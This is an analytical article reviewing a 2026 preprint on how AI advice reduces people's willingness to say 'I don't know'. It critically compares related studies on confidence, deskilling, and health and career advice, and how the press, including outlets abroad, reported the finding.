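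It also means that Caswell always had an answer of her own for ChatGPT to contradict, whereas many participants in the July study probably had none. When ChatGPT contradicted her childhood memory, she became less sure of it, at least for a second, while the July participants became more sure of the answers they gave. Caswell writes that her reaction was the behavior the researchers described, but it is closer to what they say normally happens when people meet conflicting advice. She doesn't say which answer she would have given if she hadn't been about to check.

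Guessing first does have the advantage that it can show what the advice replaced. The averages in the July paper don't show which participants dropped a right answer and which would otherwise have written "I don't know". Caswell could have counted both kinds of change by writing down her answer before and after reading ChatGPT's reply, with "I don't know" as an option.

### Does answering first protect people?

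Several research teams have tested whether people resist bad advice better when they commit to an answer before seeing it. In most of these experiments, committing first helps, but only partly.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read short classroom scenarios, such as one about a quiet pupil who takes notes and finishes the work, and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible teaching error.

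When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who judged first chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the AI first. Those who judged first copied the misleading recommendation in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored almost the same, at 65.2% and 66.2% respectively. The experiment was too small to rule out that judging first modestly lowers scores when the advice is good.

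Yan's confidence ratings are most relevant to Caswell's worry. When the advice was misleading, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 points among trainees who judged first and by 32 points among those who saw the AI first. But on the questions they got wrong, the two groups felt about equally sure, at 63 and 65 out of 100. Judging first seems to have reduced the number of mistakes without making trainees any less sure of the answers they still got wrong.

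An earlier experiment found a similar partial benefit. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. For some participants, the researchers added "cognitive forcing", steps that make a person think before accepting a suggestion, such as deciding first or waiting for the AI. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it with an explanation but no cognitive forcing chose correctly 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions.

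Bad advice can lead people to abandon a correct first judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge mock criminal cases from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the testimony. Among participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% gave the answer that fitted the evidence. After they saw the verdict, the share fell to 43.2%. Among those who saw the AI's verdict first, the share was 34.2%, but the difference between 34.2% and 43.2% was too small to distinguish from chance.

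However, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended with the AI's verdict. Another 32 ended with the right one, which leaves 32 who settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. This looks a lot like Caswell's moment with her childhood memory, when a machine's wrong answer weakened a sound judgment without replacing it.

The strongest evidence against relying on a first guess comes from a more recent paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Every participant answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability before seeing any advice. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. When participants received no feedback, a model that was wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted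 such a model only 21% of the time.

On this evidence, Caswell's third step is more useful than her first. Checking ChatGPT's answers gave her the feedback that lets people learn when to distrust a model.

Answering first can also make people resist good advice. The 19 radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues looked for signs of disease in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so some of their disagreement with it led to wrong diagnoses.

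*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with doctors, found a similar pattern. Clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they consulted an AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between AI-first and AI-second was not statistically significant for the whole test, but the AI-first clinicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

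It is not clear how much of the benefit comes from thinking and how much from the delay. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, separated the two in an essay-writing experiment with 398 people. One group could have a chatbot write text for them only after drafting a position and a supporting argument. Another group got the same feature after a matching delay, whatever they had written. The group that had to draft first later checked AI-written passages faster and spotted errors about as accurately. So thinking seems to add something, at least for writing, though the researchers recruited the delay group separately.

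None of this settles whether answering first would bring back "I don't know", because most of these experiments made people pick from fixed options and didn't let them decline. The closest thing to declining was in the radiology study, where participants could flag a finding for a colleague's opinion. Those who had answered first were less likely to do so when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer may protect people from the AI's mistakes but make them more attached to their own.

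### A better self-test

A reader who wants to repeat Caswell's experiment could fix most of its problems with 40 questions and a helper. The helper writes the questions, looks up the answers and saves one ChatGPT reply to each, choosing questions so that about half of the replies are wrong. The helper then shuffles the questions and attaches the replies to 20 of them. The reader answers all 40 in mixed order without looking anything up, and may answer "I don't know" to any of them.

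Caswell answered no questions without AI, so she had nothing to compare her results with. Splitting the questions provides that comparison, and the split is random because she might otherwise pick the hardest ones for ChatGPT. Saving the replies in advance is better because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, and the helper needs to know which replies are wrong.

The person should rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering all 40 questions but before seeing the answer key. Rating confidence after each question might encourage guessing, as the researchers suspect it did in Study 2.

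This choice greatly affects what the test can detect. The table applies the rates from three of the July experiments, all without money at stake, to 20 questions with AI and 20 without. The last column shows how often a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance if AI had no effect on which questions the person declined.

| Rates from | Refusals without AI | Refusals with AI | Chance of so uneven a split |
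|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1b | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | about 1 in 120 |
| Study 1a | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | about 1 in 23 |
| Study 2, confidence rated each time | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 1 in 4 |

The chances come from counting the ways to shuffle the questions. Take the first row, and suppose the person would have declined the same 10 questions with or without AI. The probability that exactly *j* of them land in the AI half is

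C(20, *j*) × C(20, 10 − *j*) / C(40, 10)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the results for *j* = 0 and *j* = 1 gives 0.42%, and doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives 0.84%, or about 1 in 120. A result of 9 against 1 would therefore be fairly convincing for that person and those questions. A result of 3 against 0 would mean very little.

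Accuracy is harder to test. If all the replies were wrong, someone matching the July rates would get five or six answers right without AI and about two with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 nearly a quarter of the time. If half the replies were right, someone who followed the advice on at least 83% of the questions, as the July participants apparently did, would get about nine of the 20 AI questions right, and so do better with AI than without it. The helper would have to look separately at the questions with wrong replies, and there would be only about ten of those.

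Confidence should be easier to test, because the gap in the July study was so wide, 30 against 76. The relevant measure is how far average confidence exceeds the share of right answers within each half of the test. With 20 questions, that share has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The test could detect someone who feels 76% sure and is right 10% of the time, but it could not distinguish a well-calibrated person from one who is 10 points too sure.

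Even a clear result would describe only one person. The July figures are averages, and someone who hardly ever says "I don't know" would have few refusals for AI to remove. The test also could not show why refusals fell.

Caswell knew what the researchers had found, a problem that more questions would not solve. Anyone who knows that refusals matter can write a few extra ones without quite meaning to. The simplest remedy is for the reader to act as the helper and give the test to a friend who hasn't heard of the study.

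## Digital Trends and TechRadar: false confidence or damaged thinking?

Caswell worried that using ChatGPT all the time had changed how she thinks. TechRadar raised the same worry about people in general on 20 July 2026, in an article with a headline that AI "really might be harming our critical thinking skills". Eight days later, the technology site Digital Trends drew a narrower conclusion from the same paper in *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* (Priyadarshini, 2026). The difference matters because someone can be briefly overconfident without lasting harm to their ability to think.

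### What the two articles report

In a one-sentence summary, Priyadarshini reports that incorrect advice made people "less accurate yet dramatically more confident". That is a fair account of Study 2, the experiment with confidence ratings. Without the word "incorrect", readers might think that AI advice in general makes people less accurate.

The summary ends less carefully, describing participants as "almost never admitting uncertainty". Participants almost never declined to answer, but someone who types "green?" or rates their confidence at 60 out of 100 has admitted some uncertainty. TechRadar makes the same error when it reports that 3% of participants with AI were "uncertain", against 44% of those without. Like nocode.tech, it also mistakes these figures for shares of people.

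TechRadar's account of the design is better than its headline suggests. It reports that the researchers deliberately used a model with low accuracy to get wrong answers, and that small payments made people less likely to follow the model. But it doesn't mention that the questions were about films, and it describes them as requiring critical thinking, when they mostly required having seen the film and remembering it. It also describes the payments as incentives "to be more honest", but the researchers paid for right answers, and an honest "I don't know" earned nothing.

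TechRadar calls the paper a new study and doesn't mention that it is a preprint. Digital Trends' headline and summary don't mention it either.

TechRadar tells users that the researchers call for more AI literacy and more education in checking what AI produces. In the paper, Marcoccia and colleagues only suggest testing whether such education would help, and none of their experiments tried it.

### Overconfidence, unused judgment and lost skill

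The two headlines and much of the other coverage mix up three claims that each need different evidence: that people were overconfident during the task, that they did not use the judgment they had, and that their ability to think declined over time.

Overconfidence is the easiest to show, since it takes only a confidence rating and a score from the same people, and Study 2 has both. With no money at stake, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 66 points among people with AI and by 2 points among people without it. The payment rule provides a further check. Among people without AI, those who played for money were 8 points more confident and 6 points more accurate than those who did not, so confidence and accuracy differed by similar amounts. Among people with AI, the paid group was 7 points more accurate but no more confident. Digital Trends' headline is therefore well supported, although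 the evidence is limited to one experiment with six film questions.

The claim about unused judgment is that people could have done better than they did. The main evidence is that offering ten cents a question recovered part of the AI groups' lost accuracy, so the authors conclude that AI changes willingness rather than capacity. TechRadar's headline goes further, but the body of its article makes much the same claim, reporting that people replaced "potentially correct personal judgments" with wrong suggestions.

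To find out whether people have lost skill by using AI, researchers have to test them again without it, preferably in comparison with people who never had it. The July study did not do this, though asking participants six more questions without AI would have given a first answer.

The paper doesn't present its findings as evidence of lost skill. Its introduction mentions deskilling as one of several concerns that other researchers have studied, and says the paper focuses on a different one. Its conclusion about capacity weighs against TechRadar's headline, but only for the few minutes of the task, and an ability that was intact then could still fade after a year of disuse.

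The paper's last paragraph may still have encouraged the headline. TechRadar quotes its warning that people's readiness to admit ignorance could be one of the first things they lose as they rely on AI. The warning is speculation about the future, not a result, but it sounds like a description of lasting loss.

### The MIT study of fake news

A study from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested lost skill more directly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. The team presented the paper at a conference in April 2026.

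Participants completed three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those items again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot's advice was meant to be right, unlike the advice in the July study, and the researchers had removed the six items that their system misclassified.

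People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. When they started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But they did not get better at judging new items on their own. Their accuracy in the test at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes this as a fall of 15 percentage points "compared to before the study started". The 15.3 points are the difference between tests that people took straight after using the chatbot in week 0 and week 4. A comparison with "before the study started" needs the test that people took at the start of every session, before they used the chatbot that day. On that test, accuracy fell by 6.8 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2, so people may not have got worse at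 all.

Rani and colleagues think that the larger fall reflects dependence or tiredness just after using the chatbot, and that people partly recovered between sessions. This is uncertain, because the two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That margin is a rough calculation from the paper's figures, not the researchers' own.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no group without AI, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants may have been bored by the third session. The fakes in week 4 may also have been harder, since the researchers had only 49 items to spread across the sessions. The tests were also short, with four new items per person, so a fall of 15.3 points means that the average participant got about 0.6 fewer items right.

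Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items and stayed about level on real ones. This counts against the idea that people merely became more trusting, because they should then also have got more of the real items right. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the fake items had become harder to spot.

MIT News also reports that the team labelled a fifth of the participants "Dependency Developers", people who drifted from relying on themselves to accepting what the AI told them. The labels are based on participants' written comments and seem unreliable. The paper quotes the same comments from one participant, P48, as an example of both a "Dependency Developer" and a "Growing Skeptic", someone who became more critical of the AI.

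In an earlier experiment, the same team had 80 people discuss news items with an AI system (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*). Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% during the conversations but was back at 60% on new items without the AI. Together, the two studies are better evidence that people learned nothing lasting from the chatbot than that it damaged a skill they had.

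### Just after the AI is gone

Randomized experiments with a comparison group give firmer evidence of harm, at least in the short run. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the last three questions, while the other worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a question, and in the fraction experiments the researchers told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. The table gives the results for the last three questions, in percent.

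| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| 2: fractions | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3: reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group, but equally weak people in the AI group could pass with the AI's help. In the second experiment, the researchers screened participants with a pretest taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance.

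How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored about equally on the pretest.

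Skipping a problem looks like judgment suspension in the July study, but people with AI in that study almost stopped declining to answer, whereas people who had just lost their AI skipped more often. The two results are compatible, because in July the advice was still on the screen. The two acts also differ. Effort can solve a fraction problem, so skipping one is a kind of giving up, and Liu and colleagues treat it that way. But trying harder can't help someone remember the cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams* if they have never seen the film.

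It is also unclear whether anyone in these experiments lost a skill. The comparison group in the second experiment had just worked through eleven problems and seen the solution after each mistake, while many people using AI had asked for the answers. The AI users may have done worse because they missed that practice. The researchers also tested people right after a session of about 15 minutes, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

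The same question arises about a larger school experiment by Bastani and others. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Students with access scored 48% higher in practice than those without, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a version designed to guide students largely avoided the harm. Failing to learn something is a real problem, but it is different from losing an ability the students already had.

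The main evidence that people who use AI can lose a skill they already have is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. MIT News says the study found that doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer on their own, but the researchers counted adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

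These figures come from 795 examinations before and 648 after, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills. With samples of that size, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the AI at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The system also only helped doctors spot polyps and did not write answers, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

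### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Other experiments make TechRadar's general claim about "our critical thinking skills" hard to defend. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, shows the clearest gain. People who had full AI help on 15 cases then diagnosed later cases without it with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for people who never had AI. Even a reduced version, which only highlighted nodules and estimated their chance of being malignant, raised later accuracy to 82.4%.

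The paper's explanation is that people learned from the examples the AI had labelled. That makes sense for a task in which cases resemble each other, since a person who has seen many suspicious nodules has some idea of what to look for. In the July study, however, knowing what Monica drives doesn't help someone answer a question about Agatha's hair, so the questions would have been a poor test of learning even if the advice had been right.

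*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no clear effect in either direction. Its participants played a game scored by the number of discs they held. AI help improved their play while they had it. Afterwards, they held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, with a margin of error from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. The participants who most often put their own reasoning into words did play better than the comparison group, but nobody had assigned them to do so, as with the people who asked for hints about fractions.

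*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came closer to controlling how much people used the AI. Wu and colleagues gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help, and varied what it cost to ask. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, however. The researchers used a statistical model to separate each person's initial ability from later change, which reduces this problem, but the link between independent reasoning and improvement is still a correlation.

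## From film questions to health and career advice

Misremembering Asenath's pet does most people no harm, so the July study matters mainly if its result carries over to questions with real consequences. IBM reportedly presented the study as a warning to people who ask chatbots about their health or careers, but about fifteen web searches did not turn up IBM's original text. IBM sells AI systems to businesses, and its 2026 newsletter article about a different paper, *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?*, ends with links to its AI assistants and consulting services.

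It is worth testing whether the findings on film questions also apply to health questions, because more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI figure in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

### What "I don't know" means for a patient

Marcoccia and colleagues expect their result to hold in any field where an AI readily gives a confident answer, which would include health. But their experiments did not identify the cause of the effect. If people stop saying "I don't know" because they trust the AI, the effect in health should depend on whether they trust it as much about a lump as about a film. If they stop because a ready answer makes it easy to fill in a box, the effect may matter less in health, where people seldom have a box to fill in.

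A survey participant who doesn't know an answer types "I don't know" and moves on to the next question, while someone who doesn't know why their chest hurts calls a doctor, asks a relative or waits to see if it passes. In health, the equivalent of the July result would be people skipping the doctor because a chatbot has already told them what is wrong, and the July experiments did not measure anything like that.

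How sure should someone be before acting on their own answer? Under the July payment rule, answering paid off above 50% confidence. More generally, if a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L* and declining costs nothing, answering pays off only when the probability of being right is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose someone decides that their chest pain is heartburn and stays home. If they are right, they save an afternoon at a clinic, but if they are wrong, they may miss a heart attack. Even if that mistake were only 19 times as bad as losing the afternoon, they would need to be 95% sure to justify staying home. In Study 2, AI advice raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, still well short of 95, so many people with chest pain might still see a doctor after a similar rise. The July result seems more likely to carry over to minor complaints, such as a rash or poor sleep, where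 a mistake seems to do little harm.

This reasoning has a weakness, because the chatbot's answer can also change how serious the problem seems. A person who reads that they probably have heartburn becomes both more certain of the cause and less afraid of being wrong. The film questions couldn't produce the second effect, because participants knew the penalty was always ten cents.

In the July study, people with AI took slightly more care when a mistake could cost them ten cents. It would be reasonable to expect a larger change when someone's health is at risk, but it is hard to estimate how much larger from results with only ten cents at stake.

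### Advice that is usually right

The film advice was right at most 11% of the time. Chatbots do much better on health questions, though estimates depend on the questions and on who marks the answers. Penn State describes research that found AI answers to health queries to be nearly 76% accurate, with an error rate roughly double that of physicians. In another test, examiners rated a fifth of the answers from five well-known chatbots "highly problematic", according to Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

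Copying answers that are right 76% of the time would improve the accuracy of anyone who is right less often on their own, so the fall in accuracy in the film experiments is no guide to what happens with health questions.

False confidence may carry over better to health and career advice, because people can overrate themselves even when the AI helps them. Renstrom (2026), who teaches at Boston University, describes a study in which people used AI to solve problems from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Their scores rose by three points, but they overestimated their performance by four. People often overrate themselves on such tests without AI too, so the AI did not cause all of the four-point overestimate. Still, the result makes it less likely that false confidence appears only when the advice is bad.

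Health questions also differ from the film questions in that users can bring the mistake with them. The film participants received false answers to neutral questions, whereas a patient may ask about a treatment they have already read about and half believe. Live Science reports on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found popular chatbots often fail to recognize false health claims written in confident, medical-sounding language. One such claim led to a recommendation to insert garlic cloves into the rectum. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the most reliable chatbot in the study accepted more than 10% of the invented claims and the worst accepted more than half. The newspaper adds that companies have since updated many of the models.

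A chatbot that repeats a patient's false belief gives the patient no reason to doubt it. This might raise confidence even more than the film advice did, but in a different way, and the July results can't show how large the effect would be.

### The trial with medical students

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports the medical experiment closest to the July study. The randomized trial compared diagnoses that 111 novice medical students made with a correct AI explanation, a misleading but plausible one, and no explanation. The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly raise it.

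Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harmed these students more, and more reliably, than true ones helped them. The finding of harm supports extending the film results to medicine, because the wrong advice misled the students even though they were training in the subject.

A trial with 111 people can easily miss a modest benefit, so "no significant improvement" does not mean that the correct explanations were useless. To show that the harm is larger than the benefit, researchers have to compare the two effects directly, because finding that only one is statistically significant isn't enough.

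Some asymmetry is also likely for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose that students get a share *b* of the cases right on their own and follow the AI on a share *f* of them, whether its explanation is right or wrong. Then

- correct explanations raise accuracy by *f* × (1 − *b*)
- misleading explanations lower it by *f* × *b*

If students get 70% of cases right alone and follow the AI half the time, correct explanations raise their accuracy by 15 percentage points and misleading ones lower it by 35. (These numbers are hypothetical, not from the trial.) Misleading explanations have the larger effect because the students have more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, even though they are equally persuaded by both kinds. Correct explanations would have the larger effect on people who get fewer than half the cases right alone, which probably describes most patients trying to diagnose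 themselves.

To weigh the harm against the benefit in practice, we would also need to know how often real AI explanations mislead students. We can't estimate this from the trial, because the experimenters decided which explanations would be false. In the example above, the AI would still help students on average if it were right in more than 70% of cases.

The finding about confidence is more troubling. When the explanations were misleading, the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This differs from the failure in the July study, which compared average confidence with average accuracy. Someone who is always 20 points too sure can still tell which of their answers are least certain and check those first, but a student whose confidence is unrelated to being right can't tell which diagnosis to take to a supervisor.

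The students were novices, however, and experienced doctors might notice a false explanation more often. The trial's main results concern accuracy and confidence, so they don't show whether AI makes students less willing to leave a diagnosis open.

### The public and the ten medical scenarios

A larger experiment in *Nature Medicine* tested members of the public with chatbots that could mostly produce the right answers themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Each scenario described someone with symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from care at home to calling an ambulance.

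The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally turn to at home, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the results, in percent. The figures for the models alone are averages across the three models, and those for people are upper limits.

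| Task | Models alone | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9 | at most 34.5 |
| Choosing the right course of action | 56.3 | at most 44.2 |

People with a chatbot did no better on either task than people who used their usual sources. A participant who had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the reply would have named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. The actual participants did so about a third as often.

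This is almost the opposite of the July study's result. The participants who answered film questions had bad advice and scored about what they would have scored by copying it, while those in the medical experiment had access to good advice and scored far below what they would have scored by copying it.

The most likely explanation is how people got the advice. The film participants saw a short reply with one answer. The medical participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, read a longer conversation and choose among several possible conditions. Bean and colleagues found that participants often left out information the models needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer.

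Other researchers have also found that people give chatbots incomplete descriptions. In a *Nature Health* paper quoted in misaligned bits' *Distrusted*, Reis and colleagues (2026) found that people report their symptoms less well to a chatbot than to a physician. They warn that this could make health chatbots perform badly no matter how capable the underlying model is.

Doctors make up for poor descriptions by asking questions. Ayman Ali, a surgical resident at Duke, told the university's School of Medicine that doctors "read between the lines" to understand what a patient is really asking, and that language models don't redirect people that way. Ali encourages people to use the models, but to go over what they learn with an expert before doing anything significant.

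Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In the *Nature Medicine* experiment, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

The press coverage of this experiment had a problem much like that of the coverage of the July study. *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (Rosenbluth, 2026), in *The New York Times*, correctly reports that chatbots were no better than Google at guiding people to a diagnosis or a next step. But a reader who remembers only the headline would blame the chatbots' advice and expect a more knowledgeable model to fix it. Although the chatbots did sometimes give false information, the gap between 95% and 35% arose when people and chatbots had to work together.

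GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. But the newer models can't do much better than 95% on complete descriptions of these scenarios, so any large improvement would have to come from how they get information from people, perhaps by asking better questions, and how they present the answer.

The experiment also did not test whether people take more care over their own health, since the participants read about imaginary patients. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. They might also ignore the chatbot and call a doctor.

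The two medical experiments only partly support applying the film-question result to health. Teng and colleagues show that a plausible false explanation can also mislead people in medicine. Bean and colleagues show that people don't automatically accept what a chatbot tells them, at least when the answer is somewhere in a long conversation. The July result should therefore apply best when a chatbot or search page gives one short answer to a medical question. It is a weaker guide to long conversations about symptoms.

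### When the right answer is that nobody knows

Some health questions also have no settled answer to score AI responses against. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, gives everyday examples, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep or whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. He argues that most such questions lack the decades of research that exist on vaccines or fluoride. McNeil founded Metafact, a service for checking health evidence, so he has an interest in pointing out the shortcomings of AI answers, but his point about thin evidence doesn't depend on that.

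The July scoring would not work for health and career questions. Counting "I don't know" as not correct is sensible when the color of a uniform is visible on screen. But if researchers have not established whether magnesium helps, "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer. AI advice that discouraged people from giving that answer would then directly make them less accurate, even if the advice was wrong only in its certainty.

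McNeil also notes that a person reads such an answer in private, where nobody else can challenge it. By contrast, a doctor who reads a false claim about sleep in a newspaper may correct it.

### Careers

The lack of an answer key is a much bigger problem with career advice. Some career questions have one, such as whether a job requires a license or what nurses in a region earn. But whether someone should leave a law firm to become a teacher depends on how much they value money, free time and the work itself, and two people with the same qualifications could rightly choose differently. A person's values may also change after the move.

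Waiting doesn't fully settle the question either. If the lawyer becomes a teacher and is unhappy, they still can't know how they would have felt after five more years at the firm. Researchers can compare large groups who received different advice, but they can't mark one person's decision as right or wrong. Steven Shaw, who coined the term "cognitive surrender" with Nave, says in Time (2026) that "there are things in life that have no right answer". He thinks people have to make such decisions themselves, and he worries about what becomes of those who don't.

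"Accuracy" must then mean something narrower. Researchers can check whether the facts in the advice are true, whether similar people receive similar advice, or whether people who follow it are better off later. They can also test calibration by asking people for predictions. Someone considering a career move could estimate their chance of getting an interview within three months, both before and after asking a chatbot, and researchers could later compare the two estimates with what happened. This would show whether the chatbot made people overconfident without anyone having to judge whether the move was wise.

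The evidence on career advice is thin, and even the evidence on how people use chatbots for it is mostly anecdotal. For example, *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (University of Michigan, 2026), written by a student, mentions that some peers ask AI for career advice but gives no details.

The most relevant experiment is a randomized trial of 2,302 people in Britain, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). Some participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. But in the longer run their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with the chatbot.

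That is a high rate of following advice on matters that people care about, and it counts against the idea that they become wary of AI when a question is personal. But it isn't directly comparable with the July figures. The participants reported their own behavior, and some of the advice may have been easy to follow or close to what they already planned to do. The three-quarters figure also covers all the topics, and updating a résumé is a much smaller step than resigning. Following advice also doesn't show that someone has stopped doubting it, because a person who is unsure about a suggestion can try it to find out if it works.

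*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT's advice was consistent. The researchers asked four versions of ChatGPT to recommend an opening offer for a new hire's salary negotiation, and sent each version 98,800 prompts. The prompts varied the new hire's gender, university and subject, and whether the employee or the employer was asking.

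The largest differences were between versions of ChatGPT and between the employee's and the employer's side. The difference between sides is not necessarily a fault, because employees and employers want different things from an opening offer. Changing only the person's gender produced smaller differences, though they were statistically significant in all four versions. Although there is no correct opening offer to compare the figures with, if two versions recommend very different amounts to the same person in the same situation, at least one is giving poor advice, and the person cannot tell this from a single reply.

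The film participants were in the same position. The three recorded replies about the pirate ship each named a different animal, so anyone who had seen two of them would have known that at least one was wrong. Nobody can look up the right answer about a salary or a career move afterwards, so asking the same question several times is one of the few checks a person can make on their own. If the replies disagree, that is a reason to go back to "I don't know", though agreement wouldn't prove that the advice is good.

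## How outlets in other countries told the story

Within three days of the first English reports, articles about the July study appeared in Spanish, Russian, Italian, Chinese and Hungarian, and a Greek one followed in September. The study was limited in that all six questions were about films and the researchers made sure that the advice was nearly always wrong. Journalists in several countries explained that the advice was wrong on purpose, but far fewer mentioned that the paper was still awaiting peer review.

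### News reports from Argentina to Pakistan

The Argentine technology site RedUSERS, one of the first to cover the study on 20 July, links to the preprint and explains that the researchers prepared the questions so that AI would give incorrect help. It ends with its own view that AI companies care about their products' image, which may clash with the critical attitude society needs. The experiments provide no evidence on this, because participants never learned whose model had written the advice.

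On the same day, the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru published *ИИ дает быстрый ответ, но забирает у нас одну важную привычку* (2026). The writer, Ramis Ganiev, clearly explains that the researchers used bad advice to rule out cases in which people trust an AI because it is right. Ganiev also claims that the more often people turn to AI, the less they practice an important habit. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare heavy users with light ones, but they compared people who had AI for six questions with people who didn't.

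Ganiev also turns "cognitive surrender" into a "syndrome" with a list of signs. One sign is that analytical skills fade from lack of practice, which researchers could establish only by testing the same people over time. According to a photo caption, talking to AI can make us self-assured fools.

RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster, followed on 21 July with *La trampa de confiar en las respuestas de IA* (2026). The main caveat, that the model was "deliberately unreliable", appears in a subheading, where even someone skimming would see it. The article then moves from the study's experiment on film trivia to "another threat" from AI, the loss of jobs, though the two topics have only AI in common. It cites a warning from about 200 experts, as well as 4,800 job cuts at Microsoft, although Microsoft says that AI is not replacing those workers.

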